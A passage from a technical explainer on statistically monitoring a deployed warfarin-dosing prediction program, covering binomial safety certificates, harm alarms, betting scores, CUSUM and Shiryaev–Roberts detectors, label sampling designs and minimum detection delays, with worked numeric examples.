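With both values at 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the monitor needs 59 relevant patients. A program with a 5% error rate would make no errors in 58 patients 5.1% of the time and no errors in 59 patients 4.8% of the time.

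The warfarin program has two specifications, and Bastani divides the failure allowance equally between the specifications being tested. Each test therefore uses a δ of 0.025, and the minimum rises to 72 relevant patients. Dividing the allowance limits each test's chance of wrongly passing to 2.5%, so the chance that at least one wrongly passes is at most 5%, however the two are related.

The hospital needs to divide δ between the tests if it wants to rely on either result separately, but not if it will accept the program only when both tests pass. Under the second rule, a program that breaks a specification can be accepted only if it passes that specification's test, which has a probability of at most δ. The hospital could therefore use 0.05 for each test and would need 59 relevant patients for each.

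Patients don't arrive labelled as relevant, so these minimums have to be converted into total numbers of patients. With 13% of patients needing a high dose, 72 relevant patients correspond to 72/0.13, or about 550 in all. For the low-dose specification, 72/0.33 gives about 220. The table extends the calculation to samples with a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Relevant patients, δ = 0.05 | Relevant patients, δ = 0.025 | All patients, high-dose specification, δ = 0.025 | All patients, low-dose specification, δ = 0.025 |
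|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 72 | about 550 | about 220 |
| 1 | 93 | 110 | about 850 | about 330 |
| 2 | 124 | 142 | about 1,090 | about 430 |
| 3 | 153 | 173 | about 1,330 | about 520 |

The totals are averages. A hospital could easily see fewer than 72 high-dose patients among its first 550 by chance, and it would need about 660 patients to be 95% sure of having at least 72. If 14% of patients never get a label, as in the trial of 180 patients described earlier, the average also rises from 550 to about 640, even if the missing labels are unrelated to the program's mistakes.

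A hospital that starts ten patients a week on warfarin would take 55 weeks to see 550 patients, and would then have to wait for the last labels. The program would therefore need more than a year to pass the high-dose specification, and a single error in that time would delay the pass by more than six months.

Even a good program will often fail if it is tested on only 72 high-dose patients, the minimum needed to pass, because no errors are allowed. If its true error rate among such patients is 1%, it has a 48% chance of passing, and if the rate is 2%, the chance is 23%. With 173 high-dose patients and three errors allowed, these chances rise to 90% and 54%. A hospital that expects its program to pass should therefore plan for two or three times the minimum number of patients.

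Because the number of allowed errors goes up in steps, some sample sizes are also wasteful. With an unsplit δ of 0.05, the test allows no errors at either 59 or 92 relevant patients. At 92, an unsafe program at the limit has a 0.9% chance of passing, instead of the 5% the hospital allows, but a good program is also less likely to pass than at 59. At 93, the test allows one error. A hospital that can choose when to test should use one of the sample sizes in the table.

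Tightening the error limit ε requires far more patients than tightening the failure allowance δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum from 59 relevant patients to 90. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 instead raises it to 299, or about 2,300 patients in all for the high-dose specification. The minimum is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so it grows in inverse proportion to ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

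### Results on the consortium's records

Bastani first tested the program on patients like those whose records were used to build it. On the 1,106 records kept for evaluation, he compared it with the forest alone and with a program that always recommends "medium", while varying the error limit, the failure allowance and the number of records used to set the thresholds.

The error limit had the largest effect. The thresholds stop mattering at a limit of only about 6%, which suggests that the forest by itself seldom confuses "low" with "high". Changing δ had almost no effect, as expected from the logarithm. Accuracy improved quickly as the number of threshold-setting records rose from 500 to 1,000, then levelled off. With 500 records, only about 65 patients need a high dose, barely more than the 59 required to support a 5% limit, so the algorithm has to choose very cautious thresholds.

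The measured error rates are based on fewer people than the 1,106 in the evaluation records. About 144 of those patients would need a high dose, and 5% of 144 is about seven, so two or three patients more or fewer would noticeably change the measured rate.

In the shift experiment, the program built on data from non-Hispanic White patients passed the test on that group and failed it on the patients whom Bastani describes as Black, Hispanic and Asian. The two groups, of 2,969 and 2,559 patients, add up to all 5,528 patients in the file, so the second must include anyone whose race the clinics did not record.

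A failure may only mean that the sample was too small. The records of the 2,969 White patients were divided among training, setting the thresholds and testing, so fewer than 2,969 were left for the test. All 2,559 other patients were available for testing. A shortage of patients overall is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

The high-dose test on the second group may still have depended on fairly few relevant patients. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* used 4,798 patients from the consortium's database, of whom 57% were White and 24% Asian. Asian patients therefore made up more than half of those who were not White, and few Asian patients need a high dose. Separate counts of errors and relevant patients for each specification would show whether the program did worse on the second group, but Bastani reports only that the program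 was rejected.

He found a similar result with images. He had set a classifier's thresholds for cars in general. It passed on passenger cars but failed when he substituted bicycles and motorcycles. The monitor also checked how often the program could avoid running its slower network, and that property still held because the fast network was wrongly dismissing many of the new pictures. This saved time, so a monitor that tracked only speed would have recorded an improvement.

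The last experiment varied the number of test records. Bastani set the thresholds using 1,000 records and then tried to confirm the program on new ones. The program failed with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 test records and passed with 2,000. He attributes this to the algorithm making the thresholds as permissive as its data allow. The more records it has for setting the thresholds, the closer the program comes to the error limit, and the more test records it takes to show that the program is still within that limit. He concludes that the test needs about twice as many records as setting the thresholds.

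The binomial test gives a more detailed picture. The table assumes that 13% of the records belong to high-dose patients and that δ is 0.025 for each specification. The fourth column is the chance that a program with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass the high-dose test:

| Test records | High-dose patients | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1.5% | Bastani's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
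| 500 | 65 | a pass is impossible | 0% | failed |
| 1,000 | 130 | 1 | 42% | failed |
| 1,500 | 195 | 3 | 66% | failed |
| 2,000 | 260 | 6 | 90% | passed |

With 500 records the program could not pass, because they included only 65 high-dose patients and the minimum is 72. At 1,000 and 1,500 records, an acceptable program could have passed or failed, and Bastani gives only one result for each size. With a different random selection of patients, the program might have passed at 1,000 records or failed at 2,000. The factor of two is therefore a rough guide for this dataset, not a general rule.

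The hospital with ten new warfarin patients a week would need almost four years to reach 2,000 patients. It could shorten this by having the algorithm set the thresholds for a stricter error limit than the one the monitor tests, for example 2.5% when the monitor tests against 5%. The program would then make fewer errors and should pass with a smaller sample, but more patients would receive the safe recommendation of "medium" when another dose would have suited them better.

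Because these experiments used stored records, `obtain_result` could return a stable dose immediately for every patient. The tests therefore don't show how long a hospital would take to notice a problem, or what would happen if the patients with the worst recommendations were the ones who never got a label.

The warfarin experiment also tried only one kind of shift, in which an entirely different group replaced the original patients all at once. In hospitals, the mix of patients is more likely to change gradually. Suppose that, among patients who need a high dose, the program recommends a low one to 2% of White patients and 15% of the others. If the others make up a fifth of all high-dose patients, the combined error rate is 4.6%, which is within the limit. If their share doubles to two fifths, the rate rises to 7.2%.

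## Repeated tests that prove safety or prove harm

Bastani's test would probably reject both a program that gives a low dose to 4.6% of the patients who need a high one, which is within the 5% limit, and a program that does so to 7.2%, which is over it. With 100 relevant patients, the first program passes about 5% of the time and the second about 0.5% of the time. A hospital whose program fails therefore learns very little about whether the program is within the limit. To find out when a program has started to do harm, the hospital needs a test that rejects a program only when the data show harm.

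### Two burdens of proof

Bastani's test assumes that the program is over its limit unless the data show otherwise, so only a pass, or safety certificate, proves anything. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead assume that the deployed model still works acceptably. Their monitor raises a harm alarm only when there are too many errors for that assumption to be plausible, so it raises no alarm when there is too little evidence.

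They chose this direction because responding to alarms takes resources and many changes in the data are harmless. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them. Only moving the digits consistently caused a serious drop in the network's accuracy, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. They also tried an older method that detects any departure from the earlier data. It responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, so a user could not tell from its output whether to intervene.

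Suppose a hospital has labels for 100 patients who needed a high dose, the error limit is 5%, and δ is 0.05 for each test. The binomial calculation in the previous section showed that a safety certificate requires at most one error. The harm alarm uses the upper tail of the same distribution. A program with an error rate of exactly 5% has a 6.3% chance of making nine or more errors, which exceeds δ, and a 2.8% chance of making ten or more. So ten or more errors raise the alarm, and two to nine errors prove neither safety nor harm.

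| True error rate | Safety certificate | Neither | Harm alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 19% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 93.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

A program with a true error rate of 3% is safe, but it fails to get a certificate four times out of five. If the hospital treated every failure to get a certificate as an alarm, it would usually withdraw a good program. A program with a 10% error rate makes twice as many errors as the limit allows, but the harm alarm misses it 45% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety.

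The hospital can run both tests without dividing δ between them, because only one can be wrong at any given true rate. A safety certificate is wrong only if the rate is above 5%, and a harm alarm only if it is 5% or less. The chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most 5%. More labels narrow the range of observed rates for which neither test reaches a conclusion. With 1,000 relevant patients, that range is roughly 4% to 6%, but only 13% of all patients are relevant, so the hospital would have to treat about 7,700 people to reach that number.

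### Running the test again after every label

All these figures assume that the hospital runs each test once. But a monitor is supposed to keep running, and Bastani describes how in an appendix. The system waits until it has a minimum number of labels, then repeats the test after every new label or every batch of K. It can also discard labels after a set time, because earlier patients may no longer resemble current ones. Every run uses the same δ, no matter how many came before.

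With δ at 0.05, a certificate becomes possible at 59 relevant patients with no errors, and at 93 with one. A program whose true rate is exactly 5% has a 4.9% chance of making no errors in the first 59. It has another 2.6% chance of making one error in the first 59 and none in the next 34, and so passing at 93. A monitor that repeats the test up to the hundredth patient therefore certifies such a program 7.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one test at 100. The figure rises to about 12% by 200 patients and approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

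Discarding old labels makes this worse. Testing each block of 100 patients separately gives the borderline program a 3.7% chance of passing each time, and a 53% chance of passing at least once in 20 blocks.

For any one date chosen in advance, the probability that the test result is wrong is still at most δ. That bound may not hold if the hospital acts on the first pass it sees or treats a pass on any date as conclusive.

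Harm alarms have the same problem. If the hospital ran the fixed-size alarm test after each relevant patient, starting with the first, an error on that first patient would trigger the alarm, because a program at the limit makes an error only 5% of the time. The chance of a false alarm would rise to 8% by the seventh patient and 10% by the sixteenth. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same inflation when they simulated up to 1,000 observations and rechecked an ordinary statistical bound as the data arrived. The bound's cumulative error rate soon rose above the intended 10%.

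One remedy is to give each test a share of δ, with shares that add up to no more than δ. The simplest scheme halves the share each time, giving δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. Another makes the i-th share proportional to 1/i², which shrinks more slowly. If δ is 0.05, the tenth test then gets about 0.0003, and a certificate requires 158 relevant patients without an error, instead of the 59 required when a test uses the full 0.05. With halving, the tenth test requires 194. Both schemes are stricter than necessary because they allow for each test going wrong separately, while successive tests share most of their data and tend to be wrong together.

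### A score that can be checked at any time

A better remedy is to replace the fixed-size test with one that is valid after every label. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a gambler who bets against the claim that the program is within its limit. The gambler starts with a score of 1. When a relevant patient's label arrives, the monitor multiplies the score by

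1 + λ(loss − ε)

The loss is 1 if the program made an error and 0 if it didn't. The number λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must fix before it receives the label. The harm alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 0.05.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, relates λ to the error rate that the gambler is betting on, written ρ:

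λ = (ρ − ε) / (ε(1 − ε))

With a limit of 5% and a bet on 10%, λ is about 1.053. An error multiplies the score by 2, because an error is twice as likely at a rate of 10% as at 5%. A correct case multiplies it by 0.947, because a correct case is 0.90/0.95 times as likely at 10% as at 5%.

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Now imagine that a gambler facing a safe program had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. By stopping there, the gambler would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. It covers every check from the first patient to the last, so the hospital can look at the score after each label without any correction.

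Repeated testing is slightly weaker than a one-off test at any particular moment. After 100 relevant patients, 11 errors give a score of 16.7 and 12 give 35, so it takes 12 errors to push the score above 20, whereas the one-off test needed ten. But this monitor can raise the alarm before the hundredth patient. Ten errors by the 82nd patient are enough, as are five among the first 13.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a paper on using such scores in medical trials, reanalyses a 1965 trial in which 7% of patients died in one group of 100 and 1% died in the other group of 100. The score had to reach 40 because the test allowed only a 2.5% chance of a false positive, but the highest score was about 15.3. The original order of the patients was lost, so the analysis used a simulated one. Rare events in small groups produce little evidence, and this problem also applies to patients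 who need a high dose of warfarin.

The choice of bet affects which unsafe programs the monitor can catch. With a bet on 10%, the score trends upward only if the true error rate is above about 7.24%. A program with a 7.2% error rate is clearly over the limit, but its score would not trend upward, and the monitor might never catch it. Even with the ideal bet for that program, the monitor would typically need about 660 relevant patients to catch it, compared with 145 for a program whose true rate is 10%.

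Since nobody knows the new error rate in advance, Timans and colleagues recalculate λ before each label from the errors seen so far. This keeps the guarantee because the bet still depends only on the past. Another option is to keep several scores with different bets and average them. The average is also a fair game. Cao uses a grid of bets for this reason.

The same method can certify safety if the sign is reversed, making the multiplier 1 + λ(ε − loss). If λ is chosen for a true error rate of 1%, each correct case multiplies the score by 1.042 and each error divides it by five. Certification then requires 73 relevant patients with no errors or 113 with one error, compared with 59 and 93 for the one-off test.

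The harm alarm is valid under any distribution shift, as long as a safe program's error rate stays within the limit for each patient, given what came before. But Timans and colleagues point out that a certificate, like the guarantee Bastani's program starts with, applies to the future only if the data distribution stays the same.

### Comparing the program with its earlier performance

The limit so far has been a fixed 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mainly consider a different question, which is whether the model has become noticeably worse than it was before deployment. Later papers call their method supervised risk monitoring, where "risk" means the expected loss (here, the error rate) and "supervised" means that the monitor uses true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, set it out in a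 form that is easy to follow:

1. From labelled data collected before deployment, calculate an upper bound U₀ on the original error rate. It may be too low with probability at most δ_S.
2. As labels arrive after deployment, calculate a lower bound L_t on the running risk, which is the average of the true error rates from the start of monitoring up to time t. The chance that this bound is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ_T.
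3. Choose a tolerance, ε_tol, for how much deterioration is acceptable.
4. Raise the alarm the first time that L_t > U₀ + ε_tol.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitor runs.

When the error rate is constant, betting scores can supply the lower bound. The monitor keeps a separate score for each candidate error rate, betting that the true rate is higher, and rules out a candidate once its score reaches 1/δ_T. The lowest remaining candidate is L_t. If the error rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that allows the average rate to change. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) state in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that the resulting guarantee needs only independent observations and a bounded loss, such as an error count.

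The upper bound on past performance can be surprisingly loose for a rare group. Suppose the program gave a low dose to three of the 144 or so high-dose patients in Bastani's evaluation records, an error rate of 2.1%. With δ_S at 0.025, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 6%. The simpler formula that Zhang and colleagues mention, Hoeffding's inequality, adds

√(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n₀)) = √(3.69/288) ≈ 0.113

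where n₀ is the number of patients, so the upper bound becomes 13.4%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm line would be 11% under the exact calculation and more than 18% under Hoeffding's. The program could exceed its 5% limit by a wide margin without ever giving the monitor grounds for an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed threshold in place of U₀ + ε_tol, which suits the warfarin specifications better. The hospital then needs no estimate of past performance and can use all of δ for the lower bound. Comparing with past performance is more useful for measures that have no agreed limit, such as how often the program chooses the right category.

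### Good records that hide a recent change

A running average includes every patient since monitoring began, so a long good record can conceal a recent deterioration. Suppose the program has an error rate of 2% for its first 300 relevant patients and 10% from then on. After m more patients, the running risk reaches 5% when

(6 + 0.10m) / (300 + m) = 0.05

which gives m = 180. Until then, a monitor of the running risk has nothing to report, even with perfect knowledge of the error rates. In a hospital that starts ten patients a week on warfarin, 180 relevant patients take more than two and a half years to arrive, and the lower bound would cross the line later still.

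The betting score can react even more slowly. With a fixed bet on a 10% error rate, six errors and 294 correct cases reduce it to about 0.000008. At the new error rate, it would then typically take about 710 relevant patients to reach 20, compared with 145 if it started at 1. For the same reason, Timans and colleagues derive a delay bound that is larger when the change occurs later.

They suggest a sliding window that uses only the most recent observations. It reacts faster, but a few unlucky cases are more likely to trigger a false alarm. In their tests on images with a gradually growing share of unfamiliar pictures, monitoring only the observed running average also produced too many false alarms. The betting score avoided this problem and tracked the true error rate more closely than the other methods with a guarantee, although it was slower than the running average.

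Another solution is to let the test begin again. Two old methods from industrial quality control do this, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to build them from betting scores. If G is the multiplier for the latest patient, the updates are:

- CUSUM: new score = G × max(1, old score)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: new score = G × (1 + old score)

CUSUM never carries forward a score below 1, so past success can't build up a large deficit. In effect, it starts a new bet at every patient and keeps the most successful one. Shiryaev–Roberts also starts a new bet at every patient but adds all of them together. Here are the scores after 100 correct cases followed by an unbroken run of errors, with the bet on 10% as before:

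| Cases so far | Score that never restarts | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | 0.0045 | 0.95 | 17.9 |
| then 1 error | 0.0090 | 2 | 38 |
| then 3 errors | 0.036 | 8 | 157 |
| then 7 errors | 0.57 | 128 | 2,548 |

The Shiryaev–Roberts score is close to 18 when the program has made no errors, so with an alarm at 20, the next error would set it off. The threshold has a different meaning for these detectors because each new bet is another chance of a false alarm. While the program is safe, the expected score rises by at most 1 per patient, so the expected number of patients by the time the score reaches a threshold A is at least A. A threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 relevant patients apart on average, or about 15 weeks in this hospital.

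The same number can easily be misread in other fields. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, a study of mortgage models, Xu (2026) uses two tests at a 5% setting. The first is a score with a fixed start and a threshold of 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second is a rule that restarts every month and guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. When Xu applied both to a model left unchanged since 2015, the restarting rule signalled a change in April 2018, while the fixed-start score never reached its threshold. The results differ partly because the fixed-start score tested for a fall below a set boundary, whereas the restarting rule looked for any change.

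The average time to a false alarm can also be long even when early false alarms are common. Cao constructs a deliberately bad rule that almost always raises the alarm on the first observation but otherwise waits so long that the average is still high. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors built from betting scores avoid this problem because, with a threshold of A, their chance of a false alarm within the first m labels is at most m/A. The example hospital gets about 68 relevant labels a year if none are missing, so a threshold of 1,360 limits the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 5%.

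At that threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts score in the table raises the alarm on the seventh consecutive error and CUSUM on the eleventh. The score that never restarts raises it on the thirteenth, even with a lower threshold of 20. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when both detectors use the same threshold, because its score is never lower than CUSUM's. A lower threshold might be safe for CUSUM, but calculating it requires good knowledge of how the data behaved before the change.

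They also describe a way to keep restarting while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each new bet gets a smaller starting stake, and the stakes add up to no more than 1. The later a change occurs, the smaller the relevant stake, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. A hospital that expects to use a program for many years may prefer to accept an occasional false alarm.

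Restarting keeps past results from slowing detection, but the monitor still has to gather enough new evidence. The delay is roughly ln A divided by the average growth of the logarithm of the score per patient. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which applies a related method to the same problem, likewise finds shorter expected delays for larger rises in the error rate. For a jump to 10%, with a threshold A of 1,360 and the right bet, CUSUM would need about 350 relevant patients, or roughly five years at ten new patients a week. For a jump to 20%, it would need about 52, or 40 weeks, plus the weeks of follow-up before the last label arrives.

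## Which patients to check and how often

The delays calculated so far assume that the monitor obtains every patient's label. A hospital that can't or won't do that has to decide which patients' stable doses the monitor collects and when it runs its test. Collecting the wrong patients' labels biases the estimated error rate, while testing at the wrong times delays an alarm or gives an unsafe program extra chances to pass.

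### When to run the test

The repeated test from the previous section has three settings, and Bastani leaves their values to the user. N is the number of labels before the first test, K is the number of labels between tests, and T is how long the monitor keeps each label.

Only relevant patients should count toward N. If a hospital set N at 100 and counted everyone, the first test would include about 13 patients who needed a high dose. A pass requires at least 59 such patients, so the program couldn't pass even with a perfect record on those 13.

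K, the number of new labels between tests, matters less than it seems to. Most new labels belong to patients who didn't need a high dose, so rerunning the high-dose test after each of them repeats the same calculation. A large K delays the use of new labels. If ten patients a week start warfarin and K is 40, tests are four weeks apart, and the monitor uses a label on average two weeks after it arrives.

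T is the hardest to choose, because a small T leaves few labels to test and a large T includes outdated labels. The table shows this for the hospital with ten new patients a week, a 5% error limit and a failure allowance of 0.05 for each test. The last column assumes that the error rate among high-dose patients jumped from 2% to 10%, and that six months of labels have arrived since.

| T | High-dose labels kept | Errors allowed for a certificate | Chance of a harm alarm in one test, if all labels kept come from a program with a 10% error rate | Average error rate in the window six months after the jump |
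|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 34 | a pass is impossible | 25% | 10% |
| 1 year | 68 | 0 | 37% | 6% |
| 2 years | 135 | 2 | 71% | 4% |

A six-month window contains only current evidence, but too little to certify a program. The monitor can certify a program with a two-year window, but its average is still below the limit six months after the jump. The hospital could keep a long window for certificates and use one of the restarting scores from the previous section for alarms, since those scores discount old successes without a fixed cut-off.

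It also matters whether T is counted from the recommendation or from the label's arrival. The strictest definition of a stable dose requires six months of in-range tests, so a label may arrive 35 weeks after the recommendation. If T is six months from the recommendation, the monitor would discard every label before using it. A somewhat longer T would keep mostly the patients who stabilised quickly. Counting from the label's arrival avoids both problems, but then the window contains recommendations of very different ages.

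Bastani's system can also use new labels to choose new thresholds. The test needs labels from different patients, so a hospital that both runs the test and chooses new thresholds has to divide its labels or collect more.

### What a label costs

In Bastani's image example, labeling takes computing time. The slow, accurate network takes 82.6 minutes to classify the test pictures. When the program is looking for dogs and the fast network screens the pictures first, it takes 13.8 minutes. Running the slow network on a random 1% of the pictures adds at most about 0.8 minutes, whereas running it on all of them would cancel the saving. Bastani also uses N for this spacing of one picture in 100 (N = 100), but this N is unrelated to the minimum number of labels above.

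With warfarin, ordinary care produces the label whether or not anyone is monitoring the program, but someone has to find it. That means opening the record, applying the definition of a stable dose, looking for interacting drugs and perhaps telephoning a family doctor. If this takes 15 minutes per patient, the hospital with ten new patients a week would spend two and a half hours a week checking everyone, and it should probably do so. If it sampled only 1% of patients, it would get about five labels a year, and in many years none of them would come from a high-dose patient.

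Sampling makes more sense at a larger scale. A network of 20 such hospitals starts 200 patients a week, and checking them all would take 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of how to run machine learning in healthcare, gives radiology and tissue slides as harder cases, because an expert has to examine an image to produce the label.

### Choosing the patients

The simplest design is to check patients at fixed intervals, such as every tenth patient or everyone who started in the first week of a quarter. This is easy to run and audit, but the interval can coincide with a pattern in the hospital's work. For example, if a hospital starts ten patients a week and lists them by admission date, every tenth patient may have been admitted on a Monday, and Monday's patients may include more weekend emergencies.

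Random sampling removes that risk. On the day of the recommendation, before anyone knows the outcome, software selects each patient with the same probability, b. Suppose the network's last 1,000 patients include 128 who needed a high dose, and the program recommended a low dose for eight of them, an error rate of 6.25%. With b at 20%, the sample will contain about 26 high-dose patients. Because selection doesn't depend on the dose or the recommendation, the expected share of errors among the sampled high-dose patients is 6.25%, however many there are. The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, and about one such sample in six would miss all eight errors.

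A monitor can find more errors with the same effort by checking some patients more often than others. An error against the high-dose specification can occur only when the program recommends "low". Suppose the program recommended "low" for 300 of the 1,000 patients, and the eight errors were among them. The other 700 include the remaining 120 high-dose patients. The network could check all 300 and a random fifth of the 700, or 440 records in total. This would find all eight errors, whereas 440 records chosen at random would contain three or four on average.

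The raw error rate in this sample is badly wrong. It contains eight errors and about 24 other high-dose patients, which gives 8/32, or 25%. The remedy is to weight each patient by one divided by the probability of selection. The 24 patients each had a one-in-five chance, so each counts five times:

8 / (8 + 5 × 24) = 6.25%

The binomial test doesn't work with weighted counts, because one patient who counts five times is weaker evidence than five patients. The betting score can be adapted by including the weight, w, in the multiplier for each high-dose patient:

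1 + λw(loss − ε)

With the earlier bet on a 10% error rate, λ is about 1.053. An error has a weight of 1 and still doubles the score. A correct case from the one-in-five group multiplies the score by 0.737, which is about the combined effect of five correct cases when the monitor checked everyone.

Very small selection probabilities greatly delay an alarm. If the network checked only 1% of the 700, each correct case would have a weight of 100, and λ could not exceed 0.2 without making the multiplier negative. An error would then raise the score by only 19%.

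Cao gives a more general adjustment, which starts from a prediction of each patient's loss and corrects it whenever the monitor obtains a label:

adjusted loss = m + (R/p)(L − m)

Here m is the predicted loss, p is the probability of selection, R is 1 if the monitor checks the patient and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the true loss. The adjusted loss equals the true loss on average, even if the prediction is poor, as long as p is above zero for every patient.

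Checking only the patients who complain breaks that condition. Suppose six of the eight underdosed patients report a problem, along with 12 of the other 120 high-dose patients. The error rate among those who complain is 6/18, or 33%, and no weighting can correct it because the other patients had no chance of selection. Complaints are useful for finding individual patients who need help, but not for estimating the error rate.

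Complaints alone can't reliably prove harm either. Cao shows that a monitor that checks only one group can establish that the overall error rate is too high only if the errors in that group, divided by the total number of patients, exceed the limit. In this example, that figure is 6/128, or 4.7%, which is below the 5% limit. A hospital that knew only about the complaints could not show that the program exceeded the limit, although the true rate is 6.25%.

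Checking only the records that are easy to retrieve tends to have the opposite effect. If the hospital's own clinic holds complete INR results for 90 of the 128 patients, and those 90 include three of the eight errors, the estimate is 3.3%. One solution that takes little work is to check all the easy records and a random quarter of the difficult ones, keep searching until someone finds the dose for each patient in that quarter, and count each of those patients four times. Staff must not replace a patient they can't trace with one who is easier to find.

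### Checking more after a change

All these designs can run for years without using earlier results. Other designs use incoming data to decide when to check more patients. *MLHOps* describes one called request-and-reverify, which compares new inputs with old ones and requests a batch of labels when the difference exceeds a threshold. For warfarin, the trigger could be a rise in the patients' average age or in the share taking amiodarone.

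*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) combines this idea with regular checks. The monitor requests labels on a schedule and, between requests, uses changes in the inputs to estimate changes in the model's accuracy. The researchers proved that a rule triggered only by input changes has no useful worst-case guarantee, while the combined method does no worse than regular checks alone. Errors can increase while the recorded inputs look ordinary, as with the untested gene variants described earlier. *MLDemon* assumes that performance drifts gradually and that labels are available on request, and neither assumption is safe in a hospital.

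A change may also affect only one kind of patient. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) use part of each batch of labels to check cases similar to those with large past errors, with the chance of selection proportional to the square of the error. They use the rest to check regions of the input space that have gone unchecked for a long time. They recommend reserving 20–50% of the labels for these regions, and they prove that the rule never permanently neglects any region.

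One simulation altered a small part of the input space at step 30, with 20 labels available at each step. By step 38, most of the checks were in the affected area. A hospital could use the same idea to detect, for example, errors accumulating among elderly patients on amiodarone. But it could check only the patients it has, whereas the simulated method can request a label at any point. The hospital also couldn't use the sample directly to test a 5% limit. Because the method targets errors, the raw error rate in the sample can rise even when the program hasn't changed. The hospital would need to record each patient's selection probability and weight the results accordingly.

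### The minimum delay with few labels

In November 2026, Cao published a lower limit on how quickly a monitor with few labels can detect harm. It applies to any rule that decides whom to check using only the labels it has already obtained. To first order, meaning that smaller terms are left out, the worst-case delay is at least

ln A / h(r) + 1/b

The symbols are:

- A sets the protection against false alarms, as in the previous section (a chance of at most m/A within the first m patients).
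- r is the error rate after the harmful change.
- h(r) measures how much evidence one checked patient provides, on average, that the rate is r and not the error limit, which Cao writes as τ. It equals r ln(r/τ) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−τ)).
- b is the sampling rate while the program is safe.

The delay is the expected number of patients from the change to the alarm, assuming the timing of the change and the earlier results that make this number largest.

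Suppose the limit is 5%, the new error rate is 10% and A is 1,000. Then h(r) is 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.0207. Since ln 1,000 is 6.91, the first term is about 334 patients, which is the delay if the monitor checks everyone. With b at 1%, the second term adds 100 patients, for a total of about 434.

The second term is the wait for the next label. A monitor that checks every hundredth patient gets no data on a change that occurs just after a check until 99 more patients have passed. Cao proves that varying the intervals in response to earlier labels can't remove this wait.

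The first term stays at 334 because the 1% budget applies only while the program is safe. Once a label looks suspicious, the rule can check every patient. If the monitor kept checking only 1% of patients after the change, it would need about 33,400 patients to collect the same 334 labels.

For the high-dose specification, these numbers count only high-dose patients, and the 20-hospital network sees about 26 of them a week. Excluding label delay, detection would take about 13 weeks if the network checked everyone, 17 weeks at the adaptive minimum, and almost 25 years if it checked a constant 1%.

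The 434 is a guide to the size of the delay, not a guaranteed minimum at these settings. Cao's most general version of the result requires A to be at least 10 billion when b is 1%. A version for smaller A subtracts about 281 patients in this example, plus an unspecified constant. It is also unknown whether any rule can achieve the minimum.

A monitor can avoid the 1/b wait if the harmful change also alters the inputs, because it has every patient's inputs without checking anyone. Cao's input-triggered rule averages the inputs over a block of cases and, if the average looks unusual, checks everyone in the next block. The inputs affect only whether labels are collected, and the alarm is still based entirely on the labels. In Cao's mathematical model of such a change, the delay returns to about ln A / h(r). If the inputs stay the same, no rule can avoid the wait.

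### Cao's experiments and the cost of harmless changes

Cao first simulated an error rate that rose from 7% to 14%, above the 10% limit. The input-triggered rule raised the alarm after about 1,300 to 1,400 cases at sampling rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The fastest of 12 rules guided by past labels took about 4,700 cases at 1% and 20,600 at 0.2%.

The next experiments used a model trained on Californian census records to predict income. Its error rate was 17.1% in California, and Cao set the limit at 20.1%. In South Dakota both the inputs and the error rate changed, and the error rate rose to 27.8%. In another test, Cao kept the Californian inputs and altered some of the labels, which raised the error rate to 27.0%. The table gives the average number of people between the change and the alarm at a sampling rate of 0.5%:

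| What determines whom to check | South Dakota | California with altered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,225 | 288,842 |
| Past labels | 6,800 | 8,417 |
| Both, with half the budget each | 1,253 | 16,151 |

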